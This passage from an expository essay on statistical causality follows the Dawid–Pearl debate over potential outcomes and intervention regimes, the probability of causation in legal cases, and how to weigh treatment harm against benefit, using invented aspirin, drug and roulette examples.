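Dawid (2024), in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, replied that each value of F stands for a carefully described intervention. A person about to go through this trial, with its altered software, could correctly use the survey to predict the result. For someone who plans to take the supplement at home, F would have to stand for a different intervention.

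This answers the logical point but leaves a practical difficulty, because nobody can tell from the frequencies alone which intervention the trial really carried out. Potential outcomes do not remove that difficulty. As Richardson and Robins note, the fraud would be a failure of consistency in that notation, since the people in the survey need not have had the results that the trial would have given them. In either notation, someone has to measure cholesterol with other equipment to find out which intervention took place.

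Richardson and Robins also asked why Dawid stopped at intentions. If a person's intention exists before anyone settles the regime, the same person could have been in any of the three regimes, and they saw no obstacle to giving that person an outcome for each. Dawid compared this to a statistical model with an unknown parameter, such as a coin's probability of heads. We could invent a separate result for each possible value of the parameter and give all these results a joint distribution. "Why would one ever do such a thing?" he asked, since only the separate distributions would matter.

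Dawid has the stronger case in this exchange. Before randomising people, researchers can ask what they would choose, and so observe each person's intention together with the outcome. They can't observe Y0 and Y1 together. Dawid thinks he can also drop the intention when it does not help. It may not be defined for the person using the data to make a decision, and he regards it as just one way of arguing that the regimes agree. The formula for the effect of treatment on the treated does not contain it. But without the intention, a researcher who claims that a survey would match a trial loses a natural way of explaining why.

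### Notation or content

Richardson and Robins also compared the two approaches formally. They kept the intended treatment in Dawid's model, dropped the treatment received, and showed that the revised model has the same structure as their single-world graphs. Dawid agreed that the theories were "essentially isomorphic". Greenland had said something similar about Dawid's earlier work, but Richardson, Robins and Dawid worked through the translation in detail.

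The comparison also exposed a gap in Dawid's proofs. For convenience, he had treated the regimes of different treatments as if they were independent random variables. He thought this was harmless, but it can cause errors when the choice of one regime limits the choice of another. For example, a surgeon can remove stitches only from an operation the patient has had. Dawid admitted the mistake, and his conclusions hold with a modest extra assumption.

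The table translates some claims about aspirin from one approach to the other.

| Claim | Potential outcomes | Regimes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% would recover if everyone took aspirin | Mean of Y1 is 60% | 60% recover when researchers impose aspirin |
| Choice is unrelated to recovery with aspirin | Choice is independent of Y1 | Intention is independent of Y when researchers impose aspirin |
| Choice is unrelated to the pair of outcomes | Choice is independent of (Y0, Y1) | No counterpart |
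| Aspirin harms 10% of people | 10% have Y0 = 1 and Y1 = 0 | No counterpart |

In 2014 Dawid sorted conclusions into "sheep", which depend only on the separate distributions of Y0 and Y1, and "goats", which depend on their joint distribution. A researcher who uses regimes cannot state a goat. Critics complained that this makes the language of regimes less expressive, but Dawid considers it a strength.

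For the first two rows and all the calculations above, regimes and pairs differ only in notation, so the complaint that pairs are unnecessary holds up there. In the last two rows they differ in content, because a researcher who uses regimes can report that aspirin is bad for would-be decliners as a group, but not how many individuals it harms. That is a loss for anyone who thinks there is a fact about which individuals are harmed.

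Dawid's notation also covers some cases that single-world graphs do not. In one of his examples, a medical device is equally likely to give a positive result in every hospital, given whether the patient has the condition. F stands for the hospital and T for the condition. Nobody intended or assigned the condition, so the graphs cannot represent the claim. This advantage is limited, since researchers who use potential outcomes can state the claim in ordinary probability.

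In 2024 Dawid still made an exception for questions about particular past cases. He complained that researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for forecasts. For example, he had attended a workshop called "Counterfactual Prediction" about using data to predict how new patients would do under various treatments, which involves nothing contrary to fact. He believes forward-looking questions like these account for by far the largest share of the current use of potential outcomes. If he is right, most researchers could answer their questions without potential outcomes, but someone who wants to know whether aspirin cured Ann's headache could not.

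## Whether the treatment caused this outcome, and how to treat this patient

Ann took an aspirin for her headache and recovered within the hour. Now she wants to know whether the aspirin cured her. Dawid has long accepted that such questions seem to need some counterfactual reasoning. As Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) explain in *The Probability of Causation*, before Ann took the tablet she was uncertain whether she would recover, and other people's results were directly relevant to that. Now she knows that she took aspirin and recovered, and is uncertain only whether the aspirin caused the recovery. Further observation of this headache will not tell her.

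### The probability of causation

The *probability of causation* is the probability that someone who had a treatment and an outcome would not have had that outcome without the treatment. For Ann, it is a cross-world quantity, the probability that Y0 = 0 given that she took aspirin and that Y1 = 1. In his 2000 comment, Pearl challenged Dawid to express the probability of causation without counterfactuals. Dawid and colleagues do not try to, and they write that there is "currently no alternative" to potential outcomes for questions of this kind.

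Suppose Ann was in the aspirin group of the trial and recovered, and the alternative to aspirin was no treatment. Aspirin caused half of the recoveries in that group under Model A and all of them under Model B. No model that fits the trial gives a lower share than Model A, so the probability that aspirin cured Ann is between 50% and 100%.

Together, the trial and the survey of people who chose for themselves show that aspirin harms at least 10 people in every 100. The number helped is always 30 more than the number harmed, so aspirin helps at least 40. Everyone it helps is among the 60 who recover with aspirin, so the lower limit rises to 40 out of 60, or 67%.

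Carla was in the survey. She chose aspirin and recovered, as did 90 of every 100 people who chose it. According to the combined data, only 10 of those 100 would have recovered without aspirin. Aspirin therefore cured at least 80 of the 90 who recovered, or 89%.

| Person who took aspirin and recovered | Recover with aspirin, per 100 | Cured by aspirin, per 100 | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
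| Ann, from the trial alone | 60 | 30 to 60 | 50% to 100% |
| Ann, from the trial and the survey | 60 | 40 to 60 | 67% to 100% |
| Carla, who chose aspirin in the survey | 90 | 80 to 90 | 89% to 100% |

Carla's lower limit is higher than Ann's because we know Carla chose aspirin, and people who choose it do badly without it. If Ann had told the researchers before the trial that she would have chosen aspirin, her lower limit would be 89% too. If she had said she would decline it, the probability could be anything from 0 to 100%.

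Dawid and colleagues add that Ann and an onlooker may reasonably reach different figures. An onlooker who sees Ann reach for the aspirin might infer that her headache is bad. Ann already knew how bad it was, so she learns nothing new from her decision.

Occasionally the data determine the answer exactly. In Dawid and colleagues' example, 12% of the people in a trial who are not given aspirin recover. Suppose that in a survey, 12% of all respondents both declined aspirin and recovered. They account for everyone who would recover without aspirin, so nobody who chose aspirin would have recovered without it. Aspirin therefore cured everyone who took it and recovered.

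### What further evidence does to the range

Researchers can also lower the upper limit on the probability of causation by studying how a treatment works. In Dawid and colleagues' example, 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without it, so the probability of causation is between 60% and 100%. Suppose that aspirin works only by causing some change in the body, which occurs in 25% of people who take aspirin and 2.5% of people who don't. Of the people with the change, 90% recover, compared with 10% of those without it.

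Of every 1,000 people who take aspirin, 300 recover, 225 with the change and 75 without it. Aspirin may have cured all 225. It could have cured any of the other 75 only by preventing the change in someone who would have stayed ill with it. Without aspirin, 25 people in 1,000 have the change, and on average 2.5 of them stay ill. So aspirin cured at most 227.5 of the 300, and the upper limit falls to 76%. This limit holds even if nobody checked whether Ann had the change, provided that nothing unrecorded confounds either step.

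Learning more about Ann can widen the range for the probability that aspirin caused her recovery. In another of their examples, 36% of participants recover with aspirin and 18% without it, which puts that probability between 50% and 100%. Aspirin raises the recovery rate from 12% to 60% in the half of participants who have a certain trait, and lowers it from 24% to 12% in the other half. The probability is at least 80% if Ann has the trait, but can be anywhere from 0 to 100% if she lacks it.

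### More likely than not

In civil cases, courts commonly ask whether it is more likely than not that the defendant's action caused the harm. The statistical evidence is often a *relative risk*, the frequency of the harm among people exposed to something divided by its frequency among people who were not. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the probability of causation is at least

1 − 1 ÷ relative risk

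A relative risk above 2 therefore implies a probability above 50%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this threshold, and consider it a conservative reading of the legal standard. The relative rate of recovery in the aspirin trial is exactly 2, so Ann would narrowly fail to prove her case from the trial alone but would succeed if she added the survey.

A relative risk below 2 does not prove that the exposure probably didn't cause the outcome. In Shafer's insecticide example, the 1 in 3 chance that the spray caused a neighbour's cold is only the lower limit. The upper limit is 100%, which would be correct if the spray caused all 30 colds per 100 people and prevented the 20 that would otherwise have occurred. That is far-fetched, and the chance is exactly 1 in 3 if the spray prevents no colds. But a court that rejects the claim because the relative risk is below 2 is relying on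 that assumption, called monotonicity, which the frequencies do not establish.

Courts have not agreed on a rule. *Causality and Association* (2007) reports that some American cases treat a relative risk above 2 as enough for an individual plaintiff, while others of equal authority hold that it is not strictly necessary. In *Seltsam*, the plaintiff argued that asbestos had caused kidney cancer although the relative risk was below 2. The judge, Spigelman, held that epidemiological evidence can meet the standard, alone or with other evidence.

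*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013), which Dawid wrote with Musio and Stephen Fienberg, shows that even the best possible data on a treatment's effects leave a range of possible values for the probability that it caused the outcome. Dawid, Musio and Murtas sympathize with a judge who learns that this probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and so cannot tell from the evidence whether it is above 50%.

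The difficulty disappears when the outcomes are certain. American malpractice law asks whether a patient would have been unharmed "but for" what the doctor did. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, consider a strict version of this test, which holds a doctor liable only if the harm was certain with the treatment and certain not to occur without it. Each condition is a single-world claim, so a court could apply the strict test without pairing a patient's outcomes with and without treatment. Courts that accept "more likely than not" cannot avoid the difficulty this way.

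### One drug for men and women

Pearl argued in 2000 that doctors face questions like Ann's all the time, because they usually make decisions after seeing symptoms that those decisions could change. His argument doesn't show that doctors need counterfactuals, since Dawid can count symptoms that exist before the next treatment as background information about the patient. Mueller and Pearl later argued more specifically that doctors should consider how many patients a treatment helps and how many it harms, as well as its average effect.

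In their invented example, a drug for a deadly disease has the same results for men and women in a trial: 49% survive with it and 21% without it. When patients choose for themselves, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among men, 70% of those who take it survive, as do 70% of those who don't. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

We can use the same subtraction as in the aspirin survey. Of every 100 men, 49 choose the drug and survive. The trial shows that 49 would survive if all 100 took it, so no man who declines the drug would survive with it. Another 21 decline it and survive. This is also the number who would survive if nobody took it, so no man who chooses the drug would survive without it.

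| Of every 100 patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose the drug (70) | 49 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Men who decline it (30) | 0 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Women who choose the drug (70) | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Women who decline it (30) | 30 | 21 | 9 | 0 |

The drug saves 28% of women and kills none, but it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation, while a man has a serious decision to make. A doctor with only the trial results would see no difference between the sexes.

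Mueller and Pearl also want to redefine the *number needed to treat*, which doctors use to describe how well a treatment works. It is normally 1 divided by the average effect, so 3.3 people have to take aspirin for one extra recovery. They would instead divide 1 by the share of people helped, and the aspirin trial shows only that the result is between 1.7 and 3.3. A health service that wants to know how many more people will recover needs the usual figure, because the average effect subtracts the people harmed from the people helped.

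### Dawid and Senn's reply

Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. Their rule is to treat a patient if people like that patient are more likely to recover with the treatment than without it. If a doctor applies this rule to everyone, using all the information available, no other rule based on the same information will produce more recoveries on average. When there are too few doses, the doctor should give them to the patients whose chances improve most. The drug adds 28 percentage points for both men and women, so a doctor who knows only a patient's sex has no reason to favour women.

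A doctor who follows "first, do no harm" might treat only if the drug helps more than three times as many patients as it harms. It helps 49% of men and harms 21%, and 49 is less than 3 × 21 = 63, so the doctor withholds it. Then 21% of the men survive instead of 49%, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how anyone could call that ethical. If the threshold were two instead of three, the doctor would treat, since 49 is more than 2 × 21 = 42.

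They doubt that the trial and the survey represent the same population, and they also object that individual effects may not be stable over time. They cite a study by Shumaker and Metzler in which volunteers took each of two formulations of a drug twice, to test whether individuals responded differently to the change of formulation. Shumaker and Metzler found no evidence of such differences, and the average over all the volunteers was a better guide to a person's response than that person's own results.

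In conversation with Vovk and Shafer, Dawid went further and called Pearl's analysis "utterly meaningless". This is hard to reconcile with his work on Ann's question, where he is willing to define and bound the probability of causation. That probability depends on the same pairing of outcomes as the share of men whom the drug kills. His better argument is that a doctor who wants patients to recover does not need to know that share.

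### Asking the patients

If doctors let the men in the example choose whether to take the drug, 70% survive, compared with 49% if all of them take it and 21% if none do. Mueller and Pearl suggest looking for a marker that identifies the men whom the drug would kill, and point out that 70% of men would survive if doctors could avoid giving it to those men. Their data already contain such a marker, namely each man's own choice.

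Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) build their answer on this point in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, arguing that Mueller and Pearl compared the two approaches unfairly by using the survey for the counterfactual analysis but not for the standard one. Anyone who uses both data sets can calculate the drug's average effect separately for men who would choose it and men who would decline it. The drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points in the first group and raises it by 70 points in the second. This standard analysis therefore detects the harm and also shows which men to protect.

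They prove that this always happens when the trial and the survey represent the same population. The data show that a treatment must harm someone exactly when they show that it makes people worse off on average in at least one of three groups: everyone, those who would choose it, or those who would decline it. In the aspirin example, the data show that aspirin harms at least 10% of people, and also that it lowers the recovery rate by 20 points among those who would decline it.

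Their result is about whether we can detect harm from the data, not how much harm there is. We can detect none from the aspirin trial alone, although aspirin harms 30% of people under Model B. A doctor worried about harm that the data cannot confirm or rule out still has to decide what to do.

### Counting harm separately

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes the most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, which compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had not acted. On this definition, killing a patient is different from failing to save one. Sarvet and Stensrud call harm in this sense *counterfactual harm* and contrast it with *interventionist harm*, which a patient suffers if people with the same relevant characteristics do worse on average with the treatment. They note that doctors can meet the accepted standard of care by giving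 a new treatment that works as well on average as the old one, even though some patients might have done better on the old one.

Suppose that Mueller and Pearl's drug, which either affects nobody's survival or saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%, also relieves pain. They expect everyone to accept it in the first case, but in the second they expect it to frighten people whose pain is bearable and give hope to people whose pain is not. Yet in either case, a patient who knows nothing else has a 10% chance of dying, with or without the drug. Someone who cares only about surviving and being free of pain should therefore take it whichever model is true. To refuse it, a patient has to think that dying because of the drug is worse than dying of the disease.

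We can represent that attitude by a weight, λ, which is how many people a treatment must help to make up for each person it harms. Let h be the number of people whom aspirin harms in every 100. It helps 30 + h, so the value of giving aspirin to all 100 is:

(30 + h) − λh = 30 − (λ − 1)h

If λ = 1, the value does not depend on h. It is 30 however Y0 and Y1 are paired, and the rule is the same as Dawid and Senn's. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) therefore describes Mueller and Pearl's proposal as a generalisation of the standard rule, in which λ represents aversion to harm. If λ is greater than 1, the value depends on h, which the trial does not determine. With λ = 2.5, the value is positive under Model A and negative under Model B.

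| | Helped | Harmed | Value of aspirin | Best choice | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 0 | 30 | Give it to everyone | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 30 | 60 − 75 = −15 | Give it to nobody | 30 |

Adding the survey narrows h to between 10 and 30. If doctors have to treat either everyone or nobody, they should treat everyone if λ is below 2 and nobody if λ is above 4. For weights in between, the decision depends on the exact value of h, which is still unknown.

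A doctor with such a weight needs another rule for acting without knowing h. Sarvet and Stensrud discuss a proposal to minimise the worst-case *regret*, the amount lost by not making the better choice. With only the trial data and λ = 2.5, the regret from giving aspirin is 15 if Model B is true, and the regret from withholding it is 30 if Model A is true, so the rule favours aspirin. A doctor who wants the best worst case would instead withhold it, because giving aspirin could have a value of −15, while withholding it always has a value of 0. Doctors with the same data and the same weight can therefore disagree. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that doctors who count only outcomes do not have to make this extra choice between rules.

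### Russian roulette and snakebites

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, give a case where such a weight leads to absurd advice. Someone must play Russian roulette with either a gun that kills 1 player in 6 or one that kills 1 in 7. Suppose it is already settled which guns would kill each player, and the two results are independent. Of every 42 players, 30 would survive with either gun, 1 would die with either, 6 would survive only with the safer gun, and 5 would survive only with the more dangerous one.

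If we switch everyone to the safer gun, we save 6 people and kill 5. If each death we cause counts twice as much as a life we save, the value of switching is 6 − 10 = −4, so by this rule we should leave the players with the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil think this makes no sense.

Their solution keeps the weight but gives each player a chance of surviving instead of a fixed outcome. The spin of the cylinder is random and does not reflect anything about the player. The switch raises every player's chance of surviving from 5/6 to 6/7, so it harms nobody and the weight does not apply.

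Gelman and Mikhaeil then consider an antidote to a deadly snakebite that fails in the 1 person in 6 who has a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote that fails in the 1 in 7 who have a different, unrelated condition. The numbers are the same as before, but now switching would kill particular people whose genes would have let them survive with the old antidote. They think someone could reasonably hesitate to switch in this case.

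The same death rates thus lead to different advice depending on whether fixed traits or chance events determine the outcome. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* treats a similar question as central to the dispute between Dawid and Pearl. Pearl holds that we can meaningfully turn any probabilistic causal model into a deterministic one by adding unobserved variables, and Dawid denies it. The choice between the two kinds of model can reverse the decision for someone who gives extra weight to harm, but it makes no difference to someone who counts only outcomes. The aspirin trial is also consistent with everyone's chance of recovery rising from 30% to 60%. In that case aspirin harms nobody, and doctors should prescribe it no matter how much weight they place on harm.

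Gelman and Mikhaeil also show that knowing the mechanism may not be enough to choose a model. In one example, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and it could instead lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7. The numbers determine who leaves, but they are unrelated to anything the company cares about, so it could reasonably treat the departures as random. The appropriate model therefore depends partly on why the decision-maker objects to harm. Gelman and Mikhaeil see this as an advantage because it forces people to say what they count as harm.

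Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different problem, which arises with three treatments. Using tuberculosis treatments as their example, they show that pairwise comparisons of counterfactual harm can form a cycle, in which A is more harmful than B, B more harmful than C, and C more harmful than A. The following simple case uses invented figures and assumes that a third of patients belong to each type.

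| Type of patient | Days ill with A | Days ill with B | Days ill with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Switching from A to B makes two thirds of patients worse off, as does switching from B to C or from C back to A. A doctor who wants to harm as few patients as possible therefore finds each treatment worse than one of the others. Comparisons of expected utility cannot form such a cycle. Each treatment leaves patients ill for an average of two days, so a doctor who compares expected outcomes has no reason to prefer any of them.

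### An unknowable fact and a value judgement

The case of the doctor with λ = 2.5 supports Dawid's warning that conclusions can depend on assumptions nobody can check. The recoveries will fit both models whichever one the doctor acts on, so they cannot provide the test of decisions that Pearl proposed, at least when each person is treated once for one headache.

The weight itself is a value judgement, not an assumption about the world, so no observation could show that 2.5 is wrong or that 1 is right. Dawid and Senn's rule also contains a value judgement, that a recovery gained by one person makes up for a recovery lost by another. Their strongest argument against a higher weight, that fewer patients recover, is a moral one. Someone could accept everything Dawid says about testability and still think it worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one.

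But a person who thinks so needs to know h to apply the principle, and the trial does not measure it. Dawid's objection therefore does not refute the value, but it shows that the person will often be unable to tell whether they have acted on it correctly. Sarvet and Stensrud similarly point out that patients will almost never learn whether a treatment harmed them in the counterfactual sense. They think patients may be free to hold such beliefs, but that a government which builds them into policy imposes an unverifiable metaphysics on everyone else. They add that when the outcome is death, "in general, more people will die" under a policy that optimises counterfactual utilities.

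Doctors can sometimes avoid the dispute by finding out what patients would choose. In the example, they could give aspirin only to people who want it. Of every 100 such people, 90 recover with aspirin and 10 without it, and aspirin harms at most 10, so giving it is worthwhile for any weight below 9. Of every 100 people who would decline it, 30 recover with aspirin and 50 without it, so withholding it is better for any weight of 1 or more. Under this policy, 70% of people recover, more than if doctors gave everyone aspirin.
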